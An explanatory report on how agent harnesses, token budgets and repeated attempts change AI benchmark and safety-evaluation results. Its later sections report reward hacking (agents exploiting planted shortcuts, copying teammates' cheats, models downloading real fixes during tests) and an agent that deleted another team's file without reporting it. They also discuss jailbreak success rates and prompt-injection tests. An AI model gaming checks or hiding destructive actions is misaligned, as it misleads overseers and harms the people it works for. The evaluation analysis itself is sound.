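ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra under both of its harnesses, but the matching score for GPT-5.6 Sol was only OpenAI's estimate. During 2026, several research groups ran every model in their studies under every harness they were testing, on the same tasks. Their results seem to contradict each other. In one study, the variance between harnesses was almost eight times the variance between models. In another, changing the harness altered about as many results as rerunning the same harness did.

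### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean, and researchers can split it into parts due to the model, the harness and their interaction. In the invented example from the first section, model A scored 40 and 60 under the two harnesses and model B scored 50 and 55, so the mean of the four scores is 51.25.

1. Model A averages 50 and model B averages 52.5, so each is 1.25 points from the mean. Over four scores, the model's part is 4 × 1.25² = 6.25.
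2. Harness 1 averages 45 and harness 2 averages 57.5, so each is 6.25 points from the mean. The harness's part is 4 × 6.25² = 156.25.
3. If these two effects simply added up, model A would score 51.25 − 1.25 − 6.25 = 43.75 under harness 1. It actually scored 40, and each of the other three scores also misses its prediction by 3.75. The interaction's part is 4 × 3.75² = 56.25.

The parts add up to 218.75. The model accounts for about 3% of the total, the harness for 71% and the interaction for 26%.

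The shares depend on which models are in the grid. If we add a much weaker model C, which scores 10 under harness 1 and 20 under harness 2, the model's share rises to 87%, the harness's falls to 10% and the interaction's falls to 3%. Harness 2 still adds 20 points to model A's score and 5 to model B's.

Luck also contributes to the variance. With only one run of each agent, luck inflates the variance attributed to the model, the harness and their interaction, and is hard to tell apart from the interaction. Repeating the runs lets researchers measure luck separately. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

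### The claim that harnesses matter more than models

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues argued that harness variance is often at least as large as model variance when leading models of similar ability are compared on long tasks. They reasoned that a better model makes fewer errors, but recovery from an error depends on what the harness shows the model and how soon.

They tested the claim on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three models that had similar scores on a public coding leaderboard. The minimal harness had no context compression, retries or checks. The improved harness added compression and retries. The full harness also had self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. Every agent had at most 50 steps per task. The scores are averages of two runs.

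| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal harness to the full one added 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under one harness moved the score by at most 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance across harnesses for each of the three models and averaged the results. That average was 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models, 2.37. When their scores are split as in the invented example, the model accounts for about 3% of the variation, the harness for 88% and the interaction between them for 9%.

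This is good evidence that the harness can matter more than the model, but the design made that result likely. Zhang and colleagues chose the models for their similarity, while each harness added features to the one before it. They do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere.

Their evidence for ranking reversals is weaker. They compared each pair of models under each pair of harnesses, and the order changed in six of the nine comparisons. Three of those six depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

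Zhang and colleagues also said it would count against their claim if average model variance exceeded average harness variance in a grid of similar models on long tasks. Wang and colleagues found larger model variance on all four kinds of medical task, with harness-to-model ratios from 0.18 to 0.64. But their models differed considerably in ability, so the claim only partly covers this result. When they kept only their three main models, the ratio on a memory task rose from 0.64 to 1.45.

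### Paired tests and equivalence tests

Many of these experiments use only 50 to 100 tasks, so luck can easily produce gaps of several points. If an agent passes 60% of 50 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such pass rates is about 10 points if the agents are tested on different tasks.

A paired test reduces this uncertainty by comparing results on the same tasks. Suppose a model passes 30 of 50 tasks under harness 1 and 34 under harness 2, with these results:

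| | Passes under harness 2 | Fails under harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes under harness 1 | 29 | 1 |
| Fails under harness 1 | 5 | 15 |

The two harnesses gave the same result on 44 tasks, so those tasks don't show which is better. Harness 2 did better on five of the other six. Comparing the results task by task reduces the standard error of the 8-point difference from 10 points to about 5.

McNemar's test treats each of those six tasks as a coin toss. If neither harness were better, a split of 5–1 or 6–0 in either direction would still occur 22% of the time (14 in 64), so the 8-point lead could easily be luck. Even a 6–0 split, a 12-point lead, would occur 3% of the time.

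A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small, as with SPR on Atari 100k. An equivalence test can provide evidence that two harnesses perform about equally well. Researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the harnesses. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, they can conclude that any difference is smaller than 5 points. They use 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range.

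### When changing the harness resembles a rerun

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) of Shandong University used both kinds of test. They compared three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code and OpenCode are full coding products with file tools and compaction, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. Seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four of them also attempted the other 447. Liu and Han reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed.

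Liu and Han also cut off internet access. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs.

On the hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same model and harness. Changing the model altered 26%. With two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses got different results on a task in both of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in five of these cases, and the successful harness changed in the other seven, which is about what chance would produce.

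The larger set of tasks was big enough for equivalence tests. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were within 5 points of each other on each of the four models. Averaged over the models, they differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The comparisons with OpenCode were less uniform:

| Model | Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Code minus OpenCode | −0.2 | −1.8 to +1.4 | Yes |
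| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode | −1.8 | −3.2 to −0.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claude Code minus OpenCode | +2.9 | −0.3 to +6.1 | Undecided |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code minus OpenCode | +7.9 | +4.8 to +10.9 | Not shown |

The interval in the second row excludes zero but stays within 5 points, so there is probably a small difference. In the third row, there may be no difference or one of 6 points. The fourth row shows a clear advantage for Claude Code.

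OpenCode's weak result with Qwen3.8-27B did not carry over to other models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A developer who tested only one of these models could have reached a different conclusion about OpenCode depending on which one they chose.

A single run could also have misled Liu and Han. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

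### Small differences in scores, large differences in cost

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models under three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose scored 48%, while OpenCode and OpenHands each scored 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose scored 38% and the other two each scored 46%. Only the 8-point gap had a confidence interval that came close to excluding zero. A breakdown elsewhere in the paper lists 17 successes for Goose with MiniMax, which would be 34% instead of 38%, so the size of that gap is slightly uncertain.

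The reported difference in token use is much larger, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But with Qwen, Goose's figures average only about 750 tokens per turn. That is very low for a harness that has to send the model instructions, tool descriptions and previous results, so Goose may count tokens differently. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the accounting differs but consider the ratio robust. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is more reliable because their totals include the same kinds of tokens. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

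Liu and Han found smaller cost differences, which varied by model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

A harness that sends less text at each step can still use more tokens in total. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. The conversation history grew with every step, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens overall.

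More expensive harnesses did not produce better results in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) either. Claude Code used 2.8 times as many tokens as OpenCode, averaged over the models. Across nine model-harness pairs, the correlation between cost and score was −0.20, which was not statistically significant.

Scores can also be stable on much longer tasks. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 research and development tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in each model's native harness, three times per task. The models ranked in the same order throughout. Claude Code is also Opus's native harness, so Opus ran in only two different harnesses.

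Average scores varied more across harnesses than best scores did. Each model's best score from three runs varied by at most 3.5 points across harnesses, but Kimi's average over the three runs was 5.5 points higher in its native harness than in Claude Code. The harness seems to have affected how reliably Kimi found a good solution more than how good its best solution was. GPT-5.5 trailed Opus by 7.6 points in Claude Code and gained only 1.9 points in its own harness, which helps explain why the ranking stayed the same.

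### Larger effects on scores

In *PolyWorkBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with four harnesses on 67 multilingual office tasks and found much larger differences. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first in Claude Code with 92.3% but sixth in Codex with 69.8%. GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point across all four harnesses.

These scores come from each agent's best completed run, although the leaderboard lists them as "Pass@1", which usually means the score from one attempt. The researchers also report scores that count the best of three attempts on each task, and Opus's range then shrinks to 14 points. Neither measure shows an agent's average performance.

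Starace (2026) published the hypotheses for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before running the experiment. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On GAIA's second difficulty level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a simple loop and 84% with a harness that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points.

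The tools also differed, since the simple loop had a web browser while the other harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that the gap therefore reflects both the tools and the planning structure.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, much as Epoch AI had suggested for SWE-bench Verified. Among the three Claude models, the gap was smallest for Opus on the easier GAIA tasks, as predicted, but largest for Opus on the harder ones. A test of the interaction between model and harness gave p < 0.0001, so the harnesses helped some models more than others, but the benefit did not consistently rise or fall with ability.

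*Finding the Right Fit*, by Li and colleagues, reports that the best harness changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models. Kimi K3 was the exception and did best with openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60% with PI at $4.66 per task and 52% with DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task.

Harness differences also appear outside programming. In *OfficePrism* (2026), ten models performed business tasks in five harnesses, and the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points. If repeated scores had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, chance alone would produce an average gap of about that size between the highest and lowest scores from five equally good harnesses. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the harness raised the score of the model HY4 by 11 points, with a 95% interval of 6.7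 to 15.4, while two changes of model made differences of only 5 to 6 points. These three differences are easier to interpret than a range because each compares two named agents on the same tasks.

### When a harness lacks something the task needs

One explanation for the disagreement is that a harness matters most when it lacks something the model needs to finish the task. This explanation has the best experimental support, because researchers have switched individual harness functions on and off.

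*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The first kept the whole conversation. The second shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself or stopped making progress. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the second setting raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. With a much larger window, the two settings had similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

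This fits the memory effect on ARC-AGI-3 and Wang and colleagues' finding that removing summaries badly hurt performance on long browser tasks. It also helps explain why Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent performed so similarly. mini-SWE-agent cannot compact its history, and with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. But the other harnesses also failed most of those tasks, so compaction would probably have helped little.

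The missing function can be much simpler than memory. OpenCode's poor result with Qwen3.8-27B may have come from a limit on the length of replies. When a reply was cut off, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Liu and Han then raised the limit on the affected tasks, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The gain fits this explanation but was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

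In *Finding the Right Fit*, OpenHands ended 55 runs because the model kept repeating the same failed action. In 48 of them, Kimi kept sending an edit command without the required text. PI has no default time limit for commands, which left 34 runs waiting for a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra was better protected because it set its own limits on more than half of its PI commands. A missing feature can therefore hurt one model badly but have little effect on another.

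Wang and colleagues compared the harnesses on clinical calculations and memory questions and found that many failures involved no answer at all. For a single model, the share of runs with a usable answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A low overall score may therefore be due more to the harness failing to deliver answers than to the model getting them wrong.

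Removing a feature from a harness does not always change the score much. Liu and Han took the file-editing tools out of Claude Code, then the command line, and Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the hard set. It could probably do the same work with the remaining tools.

### Similar models and unequal harnesses

Another part of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses each experiment tested. This table splits the variance in the published scores of four experiments. Repeated runs are averaged where Liu and Han, and Zhang and colleagues, report them. The interaction column also includes random variation in the scores.

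| Experiment | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| PolyWorkBench, eight models | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, five models | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra only | 42% | 13% | 46% |
| Liu and Han's hard tasks, seven models | 96% | Under 1% | 4% |
| Liu and Han's hard tasks, four similar models | 57% | 2% | 42% |

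The Terminal-Bench 4 rows use the four harnesses that all five models shared. Dropping the three weaker models cuts the model's share in half and makes the interaction between model and harness the largest part. The models in Liu and Han's experiment also differed greatly, averaging from about 12 to 37 of the 45 hard tasks. Keeping only the four models that averaged between 19 and 24 lowers the model's share from 96% to 57%.

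But even among the four similar models, the harness on its own accounts for only 2%, so choosing similar models does not reproduce Zhang and colleagues' result. The results probably differ mainly because the two studies used different kinds of harness. Zhang and colleagues compared a deliberately limited harness with improved versions of it, so every model gained from the improvements. Liu and Han compared finished products that developers had already made to work well, and each product suited different models.

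Zhang and colleagues' 50-step limit may also have increased the effect by stopping agents that would otherwise have succeeded. In mini-SWE-agent, the fairly small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed about 67% of all Liu and Han's tasks. None of Zhang and colleagues' three leading models scored that high under any harness, though their 100 tasks may have been harder.

Some apparent harness effects come from poor connections to the benchmark. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites the Claw-SWE-Bench experiment, in which changing the harness moved scores by 27.4 points and changing the model moved them by 29.4. According to Liu and Han, one harness in that experiment scored 19.1% with a basic connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The large gaps on HAL may have a similar cause.

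An improvement to a harness may help only on tasks like those used to develop it. *Beyond Final Scores* had an AI system revise Claude Code's instructions and add small automatic checks, using three system-optimization tasks. The new harness raised average scores by 12 points on those three tasks and by 6 on others of the same kind, but produced no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

### Scores near zero or 100%

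A harness cannot change a score much if almost every attempt fails or almost every attempt succeeds. On Wang and colleagues' clinical data tasks, most agents scored below 10%. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 40% of the variance there, and the model accounted for 36%. In *Finding the Right Fit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved between two and six of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, so its scores could not differ much between harnesses.

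At the high end, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93 to 95% of the tasks in Liu and Han's larger set, which left little room for differences between harnesses. But differences were also small for some models with lower scores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed about 83% of the same tasks, with almost no difference between Claude Code and OpenCode. GLM-5.1 was equally stable at around 78% in PolyWorkBench.

### Luck and averages that hide opposite effects

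Luck explains some of the smaller differences but not the largest ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had a model-harness interaction of 38 points on Terminal-Bench 4, roughly three times its standard error of about 12 points, even if we treat the four scores as independent. Li and colleagues picked an especially striking pair from many possible ones, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but an interaction this large would still be surprising if it were due to chance.

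Technical failures are a more serious problem for some of the other scores. Connection errors with the model provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs under PI on Terminal-Bench 4, and these runs counted as failures. Kimi's low score there is therefore weak evidence about how well PI's design suits the model.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse model rankings. It found that Kimi did worse than expected with Codex on a coding benchmark and better than expected on another benchmark, so averaging the two results would partly hide both effects. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) also found a ranking reversal, among agents that operate graphical interfaces.

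The same thing may have happened in an experiment on 80 private programming tasks. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness and in a neutral one called deepagents. Anthropic's harness trailed by just 1.25 points overall. But it trailed by 9.0 points on the 61 tasks from existing software projects and led by 23.7 points on the 19 contest problems:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2

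A test of whether the harness effect differed between the two kinds of task gave p = 0.003, but Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, which makes a chance pattern easier to find. The small overall difference doesn't establish equivalence, because its 95% interval runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points.

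## Harnesses and budgets in safety evaluations, 2023 to 2026

Some customers may pick the wrong coding agent if a weak harness lowers a model's leaderboard score by 20 points. Safety evaluators often need to know whether a model could help someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon, because developers and governments use the answer to decide what safeguards the model needs. When a weak harness hides such an ability, a developer may release the model without adequate safeguards.

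Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance from a model through prompts, tools, harness and budget. When that effort falls short, the model is under-elicited, and its score understates what someone else could get from it.

### What a failed attempt can establish

An agent that breaks into a test network without cheating clearly has the ability to do so, but a failure shows only that the model failed with that harness, budget and number of attempts. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game but got a near-perfect score with Duke University's harness.

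This problem dates back to the earliest pre-release tests of language-model agents. In early 2023 ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. OpenAI's system card reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at this. It also disclosed that ARC Evals had used an earlier version of the model and could not fine-tune it for the task, so the result shows how that version performed without such fine-tuning.

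A comparison between models can be accurate even when elicitation is poor. Suppose two models each solve 4% of a set of hacking tasks in a minimal harness, and each would solve 40% in a better one. The minimal harness correctly ranks them as equal, but anyone using the 4% score to judge whether either is dangerous would be badly misled.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Length means how long a human expert needs. METR fits a curve that can be written as

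P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the expert's time, h is the model's horizon and k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. With h = 4 hours and k = 1, a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If a weak harness cut its success on four-hour tasks to 33%, and on other tasks in line with the curve, its horizon would fall to two hours.

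Time horizons, the length of tasks AI agents can complete, have grown so fast that even a twofold error in measuring them equals only a few months of progress. METR estimates that AI's software-engineering ability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

METR usually measures horizons with two harnesses of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. At each step, Triframe has one copy of the model advise, others propose actions and others rate the proposals, then executes the highest-rated action. Many people suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better, since each developer had optimised its harness for its own models. METR published a test of this in February 2026.

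| Model | METR's harness | Developer's harness | Token budget | Resamples in which the developer's harness won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

The percentages in the last column come from a bootstrap, the resampling method that Agarwal and colleagues recommended for Atari scores. For Claude Opus 4.5, the result was about even. For GPT-5, the evidence leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant. Neither percentage shows that the two harnesses are equally good.

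METR also looked for technical faults on tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own harnesses. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it re-scored them. This search could only help Claude Code and Codex, so the finding that they did not beat METR's harnesses is more convincing. METR then gave Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens, four times the original budget, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

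The transcripts suggest why the products had no clear advantage. METR's tasks have no human user, yet GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In ordinary use, people mostly work with these products interactively and can correct such mistakes.

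METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work better in Codex, although METR doubted that using it would more than double the horizon. It also thought small changes to its versions of the two products could have helped moderately. Its earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not found major gains either. All of these models date from 2025, and METR expected to repeat the comparison as new ones appeared.

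In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Giving each model its better harness makes sense for estimating what it can do, but the gap between their time horizons then partly depends on the difference between ReAct and Triframe.

### How success grows with tokens

Evaluators limit tokens, turns, time or money to keep tests affordable, much as researchers capped frames in Atari and actions in ARC-AGI-3. Until recently, a low limit often made little difference because models got stuck early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that low limits had begun to matter in cybersecurity.

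AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newest models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

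AISI's harness used compaction, and Irregular's did something similar. Without it, much of the extra budget might have been useless. AISI could not measure how much the harness and the model each contributed to the improvement, but newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of harness, so the harness alone does not explain it.

AISI also tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker with enough money can raise a token limit without any special skill, whereas building a better harness takes some expertise.

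A fixed budget is still useful for tracking progress. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. AISI's best single run reached step 22, which gives a better idea of what a determined attacker might achieve than the averages do.

It is less clear how far this applies to other work. AISI cited METR's results as a sign that success may not keep rising with tokens on all software tasks, and METR's test with 32 million tokens fits that view. But The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes a later AISI study of seven benchmarks. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, with notable gains in both software development and cybersecurity. Newer models gained the most, which may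 be why METR's check on one 2025 model found so little improvement.

The same study found that models need more tokens on tasks that take human experts longer. A fixed token limit will therefore tend to stop agents on the longest tasks first, and those failures can lower a model's estimated time horizon. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported on July 3 that AISI had advised people in a briefing to always consider the computing budget when interpreting estimates of a model's cyber risk.

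### How a cutoff changes the conclusion

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every doubling adds the same amount, its success rate in percent is

s(B) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(B / 2)

where B is the budget in millions of tokens. Call this model A, and invent a model B that starts at 12% but reaches only 20% with 50 million tokens.

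| Budget | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | 12% | −7 |
| 10 million tokens | 17.5% | 16% | +1.5 |
| 50 million tokens | 30% | 20% | +10 |

The curves cross at about 7.5 million tokens, so model B ranks first with a budget of 2 million tokens and model A with 50 million.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds on 25% of these tasks. Neither model reaches that threshold with 10 million tokens, but model A does with 50 million. An evaluator who tests with only 10 million could therefore wrongly conclude that model A doesn't need the safeguards, even though the harness, the tasks and the grading are all sound.

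### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts matters in a similar way. In later tests on the 32-step network, AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. If GPT-5.5's true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three attempts would all fail 34% of the time (0.7³).

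Ten failures in a row do not rule out a substantial ability. A model with a 10% success rate will fail ten independent attempts 35% of the time, but an attacker who makes 50 such attempts will succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. This matters less for attacks where a real company may notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

The results of safeguard tests also depend on the number of attempts allowed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt works. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The reported chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons. When the American developer Reflection AI hired Gray Swan to test its model Beam, the automated attacker could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had an independent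 1.4% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 94%.

Real attempts are far from independent, however. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, and 2.8% of all attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, almost anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 26% of participants did. Some probably made few attempts, and others may have been much more skilled or chosen easier targets. Evaluators therefore can't reliably calculate the chance of success in 200 attempts from the success rate of a single attempt.

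### Does the harness change how often agents cheat?

Other safety tests measure what an agent chooses to do. Many are designed to detect reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating the task's purpose, for example by editing the tests it is supposed to pass. A harness that raises the score is not necessarily better for these evaluations, so it is less obvious which harness an evaluator should use.

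Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BaitBench*, gave agents three kinds of data-analysis task, each with a planted shortcut. In one, the data come from many sources, such as different users or devices, and the value to predict is

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

An agent can legitimately learn the first term from the measured features x. The offset bₑ is specific to source e and unrelated to the features. The training data and the public test share the same sources, so an agent can get an excellent public score by looking up each offset. This lookup fails on a hidden test that uses new sources.

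Seven agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs on average, according to two AI judges. The rate was still 54.0% in the runs where the prompt explicitly warned against such shortcuts. Some people might hesitate to call all of this cheating, since the prompt in half the runs asked only for the best public score.

Prasad and colleagues ran each agent in its developer's harness or, if they used none from the developer, in OpenCode. To separate the effects of the model and the harness, they reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode and compared 112 and 97 matched runs, respectively.

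| | Native harness | OpenCode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9% | 58.0% | +7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 67.0% | −4.1 |
| Sonnet minus GPT | 20.2 | 9.0 | −11.2 |

When they weighted all combinations of task, data size and prompt equally, the changes were +4.7 and −4.2 points, and both intervals included zero. They concluded that the harness did not explain the differences between models.

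That conclusion is too strong for these two models. If we treat the runs as independent, each change has a standard error of about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 10 points. The gap between the models shrank by more than half in the shared harness, and the remaining 9 points could be luck. The data are compatible with no harness effect, but also with one large enough to account for much of the original gap.

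The warning against shortcuts had a clearer effect on GPT-5.4, cutting its rate from 62.2% to 37.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. Adding such a warning to a harness could therefore make GPT-5.4 look much more honest with little effect on other models.

A low cheating rate can also mean that an agent did little work. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%. A harness that stops a model from working properly can therefore make the model look better behaved.

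Seeing other agents' work can matter far more than the change of harness did in *BaitBench*. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models. Of the agents that knew work passing the visible tests would be accepted but had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The harness for a team of agents determines whether they see such examples.

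The test environment also affects how often models cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple measures to make cheating harder cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks. Some models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A near-zero cheating rate on standard tasks is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave when an honest solution is harder to find.

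Other researchers use one harness for many models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used a basic agent from Inspect, AISI's testing software, for most of its comparison. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted shortcuts in command-line tasks so that software could detect cheating. Agents may also find shortcuts that nobody planted, so the measured cheating rates are a minimum.

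### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

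The tracker's front page lists one cheating rate per model and does not name a harness. Readers need the test details to know whether the ranking compares models in the same harness or whole products, including their harnesses. Either way, a model might cheat more or less often in another harness.

The small gaps near the top deserve little weight anyway. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% or Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%.

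Luck can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%, and only a very large harness effect could. The changes in *BaitBench* were much smaller, although that experiment covered only two models and three coding products. Gemini 3.8 Flash is therefore probably more prone to cheating than Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks like these. Claiming a precise ratio, such as 15 times as often, would require the same result in other harnesses.

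Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal notes that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### How one system card reports its harness

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) serves as the system card for Beam, which the company released in November 2026. The report is unusually clear about the harness used in its prompt injection tests. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user.

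Reflection adapted two public benchmarks to run in Mirror, its own harness, and warned that the scores were not directly comparable with public ones. It kept the original tasks, tools, graders and standard attack. Every model ran in the same version of Mirror, which cut tool outputs to 2,000 characters. Reflection's card reports 949 attacked runs per model on one benchmark and 560 on the other, and limits its conclusion to one fixed attack because a real attacker could adapt.

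Reflection AI then added a short policy to Mirror's prompt, telling agents to ignore instructions in tool outputs. This table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against four of the models.

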